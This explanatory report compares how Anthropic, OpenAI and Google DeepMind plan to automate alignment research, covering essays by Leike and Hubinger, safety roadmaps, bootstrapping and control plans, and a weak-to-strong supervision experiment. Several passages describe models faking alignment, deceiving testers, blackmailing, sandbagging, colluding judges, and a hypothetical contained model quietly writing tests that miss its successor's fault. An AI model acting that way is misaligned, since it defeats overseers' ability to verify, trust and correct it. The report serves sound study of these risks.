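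The author expected the approach to start failing on systems that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, since they might evade the audits in ways no human tester would have thought of. By then, developers should have automated researchers to help them find something better, so the audits only have to work on the first generation. OpenAI used the same reasoning in 2023. The essay switches between "I" and "we" and doesn't bind the company. But its author wrote that the idea had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research, so the essay is better evidence of what Anthropic does than *The Checklist* is.

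### Leike's argument

At one point in 2025 Leike was nervous enough about misalignment to write an internal memo about it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had set records for deception in tests, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release. By January 2026 he thought that the memo had not aged well. In *Alignment is not solved* he was more optimistic than he had ever been, for reasons that come down to four premises:

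1. People don't have to align superintelligence themselves.
2. They have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.
3. They will be able to read and understand what this model is doing, because it works in their own field.
4. Current models are getting close to that level.

If all four are true, what remains for people is mostly an extension of work they already know how to do.

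People can leave aligning superintelligence to the model only if the model can solve the problem. Leike argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. This is close to true by definition, but it doesn't show that people could, and he says the problem might be extremely difficult. Even if they could, they might need decades. Thousands of copies of a model could go faster, although some research has to be done in sequence. Leike also accepts that automation could speed up capabilities.

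A model could also be as good as people at research without deserving more trust than they do. Leike's evidence that models can be trusted is mainly their improvement in automated audits over six months of 2025. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic probably didn't just get lucky. But a model could pass these audits and still be too ready to tell its developers that their favorite method works. Leike says that alignment has so far been "on easy mode", because people can still understand what models write. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel more like trying to raise a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust.

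The premise about trust therefore depends on the premise about reading. As long as people can follow the research, they can check it and don't need to trust the model very much. They will need to trust it most when they can no longer follow the work, but by then reading the work won't tell them whether the model is trustworthy. So they have to gather evidence of its trustworthiness early and hope it still applies when the work is quite different.

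Even when AI's work is only at human level, reading all of it may not be practical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this number overstates the gain in productivity, but human code review had already become a bottleneck.

A reader of Leike's essay worried that if a single model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, the whole field could make the same mistake at once without anyone noticing. Human science is reliable partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another's work. The reader also expected such mistakes to become more common as models go beyond what people know, because they will have fewer human examples of good judgment to learn from. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate their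 most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes, but if every copy misjudges what an experiment shows, running it again won't help. Using models from other companies might help somewhat, and so would keeping some people who do the research themselves.

The claim that current models are close has the best support. Claude did coding, auditing and transcript reading in 2025, and Leike reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed his team's research brainstorming interview. Passing is some evidence that the models can come up with ideas, but it is limited because an interviewer judges how promising an idea sounds without seeing the results of pursuing it.

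Anthropic later tried to measure this kind of judgment more directly. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the session up to that moment, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had the better idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, 64%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

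Leike has a fallback in case this kind of judgment proves hard to automate. He says that decisions based on research taste took up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would let people get much more done, even if the plan never produces the automated researcher it aims for. But people would then have to solve the problem of superintelligence themselves, with better tools, and the first premise would no longer hold.

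### Hubinger's case for working on the hard parts now

About two months before Leike's essay, his colleague Evan Hubinger published a more worried one, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. His essay, like Leike's, is a personal one. He adapted it from a document for his colleagues and thanked Leike and Bowman for their help.

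Leike and Hubinger agree that today's models are fairly well aligned, but they disagree about how much we can infer from this about later models. Leike takes the blackmail fix as a sign that simple measures work. Hubinger expects Anthropic to succeed at training away misbehavior that is easy to detect, such as blackmail. If alignment involves nothing more than that, it is an easy problem. But he thinks Anthropic could have had the same success even if alignment were very hard, because the hard parts haven't arrived yet.

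One of those cases is supervising a system smarter than the supervisor, which people don't yet have to do. Another is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Researchers have already caught models that were only pretending to be aligned, but these models were bad at it. They wrote down their real reasons, and researchers could expose them with fake scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better.

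Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. A model that does well at these tasks will tend to acquire resources and influence. With enough training, it could become an agent with long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to act aligned during training, so that training would not change its goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25%, and said that developers had not yet done much training of this kind. He had lowered his estimate of the chance that the initial training on text would by itself produce a misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

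Hubinger calls automated alignment research "a very good plan". He still gives four reasons why people should work on the hard parts of alignment themselves:

- Automation happens gradually, so the research may still need a lot of human work when the hard parts arrive.
- Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard problems first.
- People who don't do this research won't know what they are building the automated researcher for, and can't give it useful feedback.
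- The automated researcher may need a long time, and companies in a race may not have it.

Leike also expects automation to be gradual, but he finds this reassuring because safeguards can improve along with the models. That is true as long as the dangers also grow gradually. If a new model were suddenly good at hiding its goals, its developers might see no sign that the safeguards needed improving.

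The worry about aligning the researcher itself resembles the one Filan raised with Leike in 2023. *Putting up Bumpers* offers a partial answer, since developers may be able to catch a misaligned researcher without knowing how to prevent misalignment in general. Hubinger also supports control, which means making sabotage so difficult that people can get useful research even from a misaligned model. He thinks this would work for a certain range of capabilities and buy time.

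I find no good reply in these essays to his point about feedback. Bowman's plan needs people who can judge how alignment research is going after AI has taken over most of it. People presumably learn to judge research by doing it, and a researcher who has only supervised agents for a few years may have lost the skill or never acquired it. Hubinger proposes that people keep working on the hard problems and focus automation on those problems too.

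### What Anthropic says in its own name in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals it has met or changed, contains the original alignment goal, due on October 1. Anthropic wanted to be more systematic about upholding Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. It planned to keep the public version up to date and check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. It also planned to assess each major model's alignment, partly by examining the model's internal workings, and to test those assessments on models it had deliberately misaligned.

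This goal included no target for automating alignment research, but part of it would apply to automated researchers. Anthropic said it would audit internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research if they were significantly more capable than their predecessors. A model could start work before its audit if the company's Responsible Scaling Officer gave temporary approval. A misaligned model could therefore run experiments for some time before the audit was finished.

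*When AI builds itself*, from June, discusses the future of human researchers in more detail. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, and they use "we" throughout. They describe the human role as narrowing at every step of AI development. They think people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. But they say research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that models are bad at for a while and then learn.

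Favaro and Clark think progress is unlikely to stall. They think AI will probably do most of the development while people set the research directions and judge the results. In a more extreme future, AI systems would build their own successors, and people would mostly move to overseeing and verifying a growing "virtual lab". They are least certain about what would happen to alignment in that future. Models might discover solutions that people haven't found, or be wise enough to stop if they can't, or today's rare cases of misalignment might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. They also say that we might be unable to build the tools to tell which of these was happening. They favor having the option of a verified slowdown, and expect that Anthropic would take part if the other leading developers did.

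Anthropic endorsed automated alignment research more directly on August 28, in a post about an experiment in which Claude corrected faults in other models. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that automating this research is becoming more important if safety work is to keep pace. It also says that automating the alignment part of a model's training "could become practical in the near term", and that Anthropic plans to study this on production-grade models. The research report behind the post, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement in its first paragraph. Anthropic itself now shares the aim of automating the research, though the August post does not go as far as Leike's hope for a model that people trust more than themselves.

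On October 19, Anthropic (2026) updated its roadmap and retired the alignment goal. It had kept the constitution current, and its recent model assessments all included evidence from models' internal workings. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company no longer runs it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. That is mildly reassuring, but the goal covered only conflicts that Claude could detect, so the result can't rule out conflicts that Claude would miss.

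Anthropic wrote that it wanted more time to think about which alignment goals are most effective and would publish more about this. In the meantime, it has retained one commitment from the old goal, to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Other goals on the October list are relevant to automated research. By January 1, 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for concerning behavior by employees or AI systems. By January 15, it intends to publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or to explain why it hasn't.

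In the same roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, in fields including AI itself, as soon as early 2027. By then, the company expects to have accomplished most of its goals, and the list still includes consistent alignment audits and "other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution". This wording is unchanged from the May version, when the alignment goal was still active. Anthropic may well continue the audits, but as of October 19 its roadmap had no dated alignment goal for the period when the company thinks full automation could begin.

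## Google DeepMind's plan to use automation to speed up alignment research

Google DeepMind also wants AI to speed up alignment research, but unlike OpenAI in 2023, it has not made building an automated alignment researcher its main goal. Its safety researchers mostly look for methods that would make any advanced AI safe, whether or not it does research. They still expect AI to do much of their work, and think it may make human researchers obsolete before anyone builds superintelligence.

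### Counting on other people's tools

DeepMind's alignment team outlined its plan in a talk in early 2023, a few months before OpenAI announced its superalignment team. The company, which became Google DeepMind that April, had not officially endorsed the team's views. Like OpenAI, the team was interested in scalable oversight, but it was less confident that such methods would work by default. It therefore relied more on ways to detect a dangerous model, such as studying its internal workings and testing what it could do.

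The DeepMind team described AI tools for alignment research as a major part of OpenAI's plan and a less prominent part of its own. It mostly counted on DeepMind's capabilities teams or alignment researchers elsewhere to build them. In its talk, the team did not propose automating the tasks specific to alignment, which Leike's team at OpenAI would soon set out to do.

By August 2024 the team had been renamed AGI Safety & Alignment and had 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. In a summary of its work, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the team's three "big bets" from the previous year and a half included amplified oversight, interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) and frontier safety (finding out whether models could cause a catastrophe), but not automating alignment research.

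In its oversight work, the team was training language models to be better proxies for the human judges in its debate experiments, where two AI systems argue against each other. In a discussion of the summary, a team member wrote that they would want to "bootstrap alignment" in small steps, so that the AI systems in a debate never got too far ahead of their judge. Bootstrapping became much more important in the team's next plan.

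Google DeepMind's safety team advertised for more staff in February 2025 and listed six concrete goals for the year. It left out preparing for the automation of machine learning research because it didn't yet know what that preparation would look like. The advertisement also mentions a small engineering group that supports the safety researchers, with room for creative work "to speed up alignment research". Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside list of the company's safety teams, labels this group "automated alignment research". That label may be right, but the team described the group's job as infrastructure.

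Shah, who leads the team, guessed in the advertisement that a modest percentage increase in staff would have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in compute. None of the team's projects was short of compute. OpenAI's superalignment team complained that it had too little compute, perhaps partly because its strategy was to turn compute into alignment. Automated researchers would presumably make compute more of a constraint for Google DeepMind's team too, since adding compute would then be close to adding staff.

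### A means and not the aim

The team published its new plan in April 2025, in the long paper by Shah and colleagues. The paper carries more weight than most research papers because Google (2025) introduced it to the public as "our views on AGI safety and security".

Shah and colleagues agree that developers should automate alignment research when they can, but they view automation "as a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim". They contrast this with the approach that Leike, Schulman and Wu published for OpenAI in August 2022. By 2025 the comparison was somewhat out of date, since OpenAI's superalignment team no longer existed. However, Leike had taken the idea to Anthropic, so the contrast applies there.

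The plans differ mainly in what the researchers try to build first. Leike wanted a research tool, while Shah and colleagues want methods for every kind of system up to a level they call Exceptional AGI. A system at that level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The methods would cover an automated alignment researcher as well as, for example, an agent that writes security software. Shah and colleagues say their approach can be "specialized" to produce AI that does safety research, although that isn't its main target.

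Google DeepMind also wants an "anytime" approach, made of measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training. Unlike a plan that depends on automation, this would leave Google DeepMind with methods to use if AI turned out to be bad at alignment research. If powerful AI arrived unexpectedly early, the company could apply those methods without waiting for an automated researcher to invent something better. The disadvantage is that a general approach gives less attention to the particular problems of research, such as how to train a model on fuzzy tasks.

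### Why safety research would have to speed up

Shah and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. AI systems that do research could produce better AI systems, which would do research faster still. To judge whether this loop would run away or die down, they borrow a model from economics:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI software. I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

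Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Software that is twice as efficient can then do twice as much research, so I equals cA. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 15% faster when λ is 1.2, so progress keeps accelerating, and about 11% slower when λ is 0.83.

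The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In fields such as computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overestimates growth because it leaves out the compute that experiments need, and underestimates it because it holds the stock of computers fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for, which is about as much as the evidence can support.

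Google DeepMind sees two dangers in such a loop. A misaligned AI could sabotage the research it does, which Google DeepMind would handle like any other kind of misalignment. The larger danger is that AI could acquire abilities that existing safety methods don't cover before people have worked out a defense. Google DeepMind's plan is to use AI on safety research as well, so that safety research keeps pace.

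In the near term, Google DeepMind expects AI to help with separate tasks, such as implementing experiments, creating datasets and building the models that score other models. Capabilities researchers need the same things, so it expects safety and capabilities research to speed up at roughly similar rates. It makes no prediction for the longer term, but says developers might have to invest more in applying AI to safety if automation turned out to favor capabilities. How to do so would depend on what future systems are good at, and Google DeepMind leaves that question to future work.

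This omission matters more because the plan also postpones other problems, including the new risks that superintelligence would bring. Shah and colleagues justify this by assuming that AI's capabilities grow fairly smoothly as compute and research effort increase, so that people will see new dangers coming. They don't assume that capabilities grow smoothly over calendar time, and during a runaway period several steps could happen within a few months. They therefore expect to foresee the postponed risks in time only "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel".

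The plan relies on automation, although automation isn't its aim. In their summary, Shah and colleagues concede that their approach would be stronger if it covered the possibility that automated researchers will develop future safety measures.

### How aligned systems would align their successors

They do sketch what would happen if AI approached superintelligence. The reasoning is short, and it goes roughly like this:

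1. AI speeds up safety research well before superintelligence exists.
2. Because AI improves fairly smoothly, it reaches the level of the best human researchers before it goes far beyond them. At some point automated researchers may make human ones obsolete.
3. If people have aligned those automated researchers, the AI systems can design the next generation and align it, and do this better than people would.
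4. The new generation does the same for its own successors.

This is bootstrapping, which Shah and colleagues expect to be "a key part" of safety if anyone ever develops superintelligence.

Google DeepMind's plan to speed up alignment research with automation requires an aligned model. The company has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is training the model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and only this one can produce an aligned model. The second is control, in which developers assume the training may have failed and treat the model like an employee they don't trust, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

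Suppose a company asks a misaligned but well-contained model to write tests of its successor's honesty. Restrictions prevent the model from copying itself to another computer, and a monitor would catch any blatant sabotage. The model writes forty sensible tests, but none of them would detect the fault it shares with its successor. The successor passes, even though the model hasn't done anything forbidden.

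Shah and colleagues give two reasons why containment isn't enough for automated alignment research. First, people may be unable to verify new research, so sabotage is harder to stop than in other work. Second, preventing severe harm is a lower standard than getting good work. A model that quietly does a mediocre job harms nobody directly, but bootstrapping needs a model that will "try its best".

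Hubinger is more hopeful about control, at least for a certain range of capabilities. The two views may be compatible. People have some protection against a model that holds back when they can grade the outcome of its task, such as lowering the blackmail rate, but much less when the task is to decide which tests are worth writing.

An aligned model could also do its best and be wrong. Shah and colleagues define this as a mistake, not misalignment, and leave mistakes out of their plan because ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, should make severe harm from them very unlikely. This is sensible for an AI that runs a power grid but less reassuring for one that aligns its successor, because a mistake there could produce a misaligned system, and by then people might not be able to design a test that would reveal it.

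For the period the plan covers in detail, all this is consistent with the refusal to make automation the aim. Shah and colleagues were choosing what human researchers should work on in 2025, and they could expect machines to take over that work eventually without organizing current research around it. But the contrast with OpenAI mostly disappears in the longer term. Like Leike in 2023, Shah and colleagues want people to align only the earlier systems, in their case up to the level of top human experts, and expect those systems or their successors to do the rest. If anything, they go further than Leike, since he still wanted people in the loop, while they say that human researchers may become obsolete.

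### What counts as a correct judgment

Google DeepMind's plan keeps human judgment as the standard. Shah and colleagues define good oversight as feedback that matches what a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

One of Google DeepMind's examples is a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wants. If a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly decide whether the flaw is real. The aim is to get the verdict the lawyer would reach after understanding the whole contract, without anyone having to read it all.

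The same definition works for alignment research. Suppose an AI proposes a training method and predicts that it will make the next model honest. A researcher skims the proposal and approves it, but would have rejected it after a year of study with access to everything the AI knew. By this definition, rejection is the correct judgment, so an AI judge should reject the proposal rather than defer to the researcher's approval.

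Under the plan, the right answer is the one people would have given, and in principle this would hold even if they stopped checking the AI's work altogether. Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight generally keeps people in the loop during training, evaluation and monitoring, to make sure that it upholds their values. But AI can imitate some parts of human judgment, and people can delegate parts of it as their trust in the AI grows. The plan leaves open what form people's involvement should take.

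But nobody can observe that ideal answer. When an AI judge disagrees with a researcher, either the judge is wrong or the researcher hasn't thought for long enough, and the definition gives no way to tell which. Shah and colleagues consider training AI to model people's biases and correct for them. For example, they mention that models trained on people's ratings learn to reward long answers, perhaps because raters like informative ones. Few people would object to correcting for length, but the same kind of correction could dismiss a researcher's well-founded distrust of an AI's plan as another bias. If people are to keep setting the standard in practice, they need the final say on what counts as a bias.

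Oversight is also difficult when the AI can't put its reasons into words. For example, it may have learned from a huge amount of data that certain experiments tend to fail, but have no argument for this that a person could follow. Shah and colleagues say that oversight should be able to take such reasons into account, but most of their methods rely on explanations and arguments. Research taste may consist largely of such reasons. If so, a judge who accepts only explicit arguments could reject some of an automated researcher's best ideas, but would have little to check if they accepted its hunches.

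### Older models as judges

Having people examine everything a powerful system does would cost too much, even if they had help. Shah and colleagues therefore want cheaper AI judges to do most of the oversight. During training, a judge scores the model's outputs. After release, it monitors the model for bad behavior and refers the most suspicious cases to more expensive overseers.

A misaligned judge might deliberately ignore bad behavior by the model it is judging, which Google DeepMind calls collusion. It suggests bootstrapping as one natural way to prevent this. The previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, would judge the new one. This is a more modest use of bootstrapping than the one for superintelligence, because the older model only evaluates the newer one's work and people still design the training.

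If developers can't assume that the judge is aligned, they can choose one that is too weak to collude. They can also test it, with a good chance of catching collusion, because a colluding judge has to overlook the bad behavior almost every time. Reporting it even half the time would probably be enough to train the behavior away, or to expose the model after release. To run the test, researchers can alter real outputs slightly to include a fault and see whether the judge reports it. The test could still fail if both models coordinated on some feature of the input that nobody thought to test. But it is a much better check than people have on open-ended research, because researchers know which fault they planted in a transcript, while an unsolved problem has no known answer to compare with.

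When the paper came out, a reader objected to the premise that developers would have an aligned model to start from. The reader wrote that no current model is fully aligned and that none will be soon. The reader expected each generation to be at most as well aligned as the one before, and probably less. Goodhart's law would make this worse, since a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimizes for it.

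One of the paper's authors replied that alignment could just as well improve from one generation to the next. A more capable model may be better at finding situations in which its successor would misbehave, so developers can train the successor on a wider variety of them. The author also asked which measure was supposed to be under optimization pressure, and thought the appeal to Goodhart's law amounted to little more than a claim that something could go wrong. In the end, the author thought that training on human feedback works today, while the reader thought it only hides problems, since people can still trick models into breaking their rules.

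Small differences between generations would compound. If each generation had 10% fewer faults than the last, about a third of the original number would remain after ten generations. If each had 10% more, there would be about two and a half times as many. Neither side had evidence about which is more likely.

The reply to the reader's objection is strongest for faults that the older model would flag if shown them, because a better search finds more of these and training can remove them. It doesn't help when the older model's own standards are faulty. If that model rates slight overconfidence as acceptable, it could search a million situations and never flag it. The objection is most serious for errors of judgment that both generations of model share, and people would have to find those some other way.

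### Shah's case for adapting later

Shah gave his own view of automation in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he emphasized that his opinions were his alone. They are still useful evidence because they go further than the paper on the question it left open.

Shah thinks that most alignment research can consist of looking at what goes wrong with current models, forecasting what will go wrong with the next few, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning. This looks a lot like capabilities research, so an AI that greatly accelerates capabilities research should be able to accelerate alignment research too, as long as the company is willing to devote compute to it. He said the two differ a lot today, but he expected the differences to be relatively small by the time AI could automate such research. So he saw little point in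 preparing now. Nobody knows what automated research will look like, and he thought it much more efficient to work on other things and adapt when it arrives.

This depends a good deal on what alignment research will involve. If Shah is right that ordinary methods will be enough, automated researchers should be about as useful for safety as for capabilities. If Hubinger is right that the hard parts are still to come, much of the work may consist of judgments that are hard to score, and METR found models weaker at those. The condition about compute is also serious, as OpenAI's superalignment team found.

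Shah gave an example of how early preparation can commit a company to the wrong approach. Two or three years before the interview, some people wanted to add more alignment research to models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since moved toward filtering such text out. Stories and papers about malicious AI might teach a model to behave that way, and detailed knowledge of its developers' defenses would make them easier for a misaligned model to evade.

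The example also shows a problem for automated alignment research that waiting won't solve. A good alignment researcher has to know how developers catch misaligned models, but a model that might be misaligned shouldn't have that knowledge. A company could train a separate model for the research and give the knowledge only to that model, but the company would then have to be especially confident that the research model was aligned.

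Waiting is reasonable if there will be time to adapt. Shah expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so he expected years to pass between the first automation and a full intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he says his team usually plans for between three months and five years ahead. But Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If Google DeepMind's systems are close to that, the time to adapt has more or less arrived.

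Shah was more worried about governance, because the institutions that decide how to use AI could fall far behind even if alignment research is successfully automated. Governance calls for quite different skills, so AI that is good at machine learning research may not help much. Capabilities researchers are also eager to use AI to speed up their work, but he didn't get the sense that people who work on governance are. He said speeding up governance was one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

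He also told Wiblin that his team was now limited less by a lack of ideas than by its capacity to implement them. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running quickly, and a change meant to improve safety can make it worse at meeting any of the others. An automated researcher that invented a dozen new safety methods a week would do little to solve this problem. Agents might help if they did the engineering and checked each change against all the other requirements, but somebody would still have to persuade the other teams to accept the change.

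### The turn to current Gemini models

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team is now "fully in the midgame" and focuses more on getting its work into Google's products. They still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of the team's overall vision.

The biggest change is a new area called Deep Alignment. The team had previously favored conceptual approaches that might work even for superintelligence. It avoided the safety problems of current Gemini models, which took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams on aligning those models, for reasons that have a lot to do with automated research:

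- Current models are probably similar enough to the future systems that will substantially accelerate AI research. Progress on aligning them therefore has a good chance of carrying over.
- Choices made now may affect how well aligned later systems are. The team's example is whether people can read a model's written reasoning.
- If AI develops very quickly, near-future Gemini models might themselves drive the research that produces their successors. It would then be important to have aligned those particular models.

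The last reason implies a much shorter timeline for the bootstrapping argument. In 2025, the plan described aligned systems that would align their successors as a distant possibility, in connection with superintelligence. A year later, the team was working on models that might soon play a similar role. Its published work in the new area is fairly practical. The researchers studied which stages of training determine Gemini's safety and why simple filters on the training data fail. They also tried training models on synthetic documents that describe good behavior.

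The team still partly holds its old view. In a recruitment post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say they expect that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to the ones that pose serious risks. This seems to conflict with the first reason for Deep Alignment. They may mean that most such work won't transfer but that the team can pick out the projects that will, which is how the July summary describes the team's method. They also admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to some useful work on present ones.

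The team now usually designs safety methods for AI that has roughly human "raw intelligence" but speeds up progress enormously through other advantages, such as working faster. Automation is still not the team's aim, but this description is close to that of an automated researcher, which could do the team's own work.

AI already assists with some of that job. Shah and Farquhar describe agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly report how a safety technique changed its behavior. Several Deep Alignment projects have used these agents. Applicants to the team can use coding agents in every engineering interview, and Shah and Farquhar expect most applicants who don't use them to fail. People still choose the projects, and Shah and Farquhar don't say how much of the research AI does.

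The team's near-term safety plans fit less well with bootstrapping. Farquhar and Shah expect safety to depend on their control measures "in the near future". Shah had told Wiblin that control would probably be the basis for arguing that Gemini was safe to use inside the company, at least with respect to misalignment. But according to the 2025 paper, control can't support bootstrapping, because a contained model may not do its best. If Gemini starts to drive AI research while Google DeepMind still relies on control, the company may be able to argue that the model won't cause a disaster but still lack good grounds to trust its work on the next model.

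Farquhar and Shah seem aware of this. They call alignment "the only potentially scalable approach that we know of" and plan to keep investing in research on aligning very powerful systems. Geoffrey Irving, who led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team in 2023 and has since cofounded a research organization called Resolution, is less sure that this research will be enough. Reed (2026) reports from a June interview that Irving thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. That transition is when Google DeepMind would have to start relying on AI systems to align their successors.

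## Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

It is hard to study how people would supervise an AI much smarter than themselves. If researchers can tell whether the AI's answers are right, they aren't testing the situation that worries them, but if they can't, they have no way to score the result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI's superalignment team in December 2023, got around this by having a small language model, standing in for people, teach a much larger one. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how much worse the larger model did because its teacher was weak.

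In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to supervise a stronger model with a weaker one. By the measure OpenAI's team introduced, they did about four times as well as two human researchers.

### Learning from a poor teacher

Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers to a task, which made it a passable but error-prone teacher. They had it label new examples and trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They then trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well the student could have done, and called this result the ceiling.

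The team hoped the student would do better than its teacher instead of copying the teacher's mistakes, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, at least roughly, whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to get the model to use what it has already learned.

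Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this works:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (fully supervised strong model − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has gained 4.6 of the 20 possible points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 0.97. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

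OpenAI's results were mixed. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap when taught by a model roughly at GPT-2's level. It closed nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. But when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, models trained simply on the teacher's labels usually closed only about 10% of the gap. That was a bad sign, because such predictions supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

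The team also tried a small-scale version of bootstrapping. They put two models of intermediate size between the small model and the largest one, and had each model teach the next. Compared with having the small model teach the largest one directly, this helped a good deal with chess puzzles and slightly with language tasks, but not at all with predicting people's preferences.

A small model is an imperfect substitute for a human supervisor, and Burns and colleagues named two ways in which supervising a superhuman model could be harder than their experiments suggest. First, future models will probably know a lot about how people think, which may make people's mistakes easy to copy. Larger students in the experiments copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, but possibly only because a small model's mistakes are hard to imitate. Second, GPT-4 had learned from text by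 people who could already do these tasks well, and a superhuman model may have no such text to learn from.

### Nine copies of Claude

The team behind Anthropic's experiment included Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, starts from the shortage of alignment researchers, whose work on well-specified problems takes time away from vaguer and riskier ones that need human judgment. The team wanted to hand the well-specified problems to AI and so turn compute into progress on alignment, which had been Leike's strategy at OpenAI.

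The researchers used two small, openly available Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours, so ideas could be tested quickly. The models had to choose the better of two chat responses, or decide whether a solution to a math or coding problem was correct. The agents would develop their methods on the chat data, and the researchers set aside the math and coding data to test whether those methods worked on other tasks.

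Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third had the student infer the labels itself, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher. Their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23.

The researchers then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and had the code for the human researchers' methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so to test a method, an agent had to send its predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR. Agents could do this any number of times. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a total cost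 of about $18,000, they had reached a PGR of 0.97.

The researchers had given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. For example, they suggested that one use tools for studying a model's internal workings and that another change how much weight each training example gets. Nine agents that started without any suggestions soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. They improved more slowly and finished with lower scores than the agents given suggestions, but still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

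More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In less formal trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow, which often ran a small experiment to test an assumption before committing to full training. Agents also did much worse when they started from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted compute on them. The most useful guidance people gave was to point the agents in different directions and then let them work without further instructions.

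### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simplest scored 0.68 and works like this:

1. The teacher labels every pair of chat responses and gives its confidence in each label.
2. The student trains only on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and goes through them twice.
3. The same student then trains on all the examples, going through them three times. It now learns at half the speed, so the less reliable labels can't easily undo what it has already learned.

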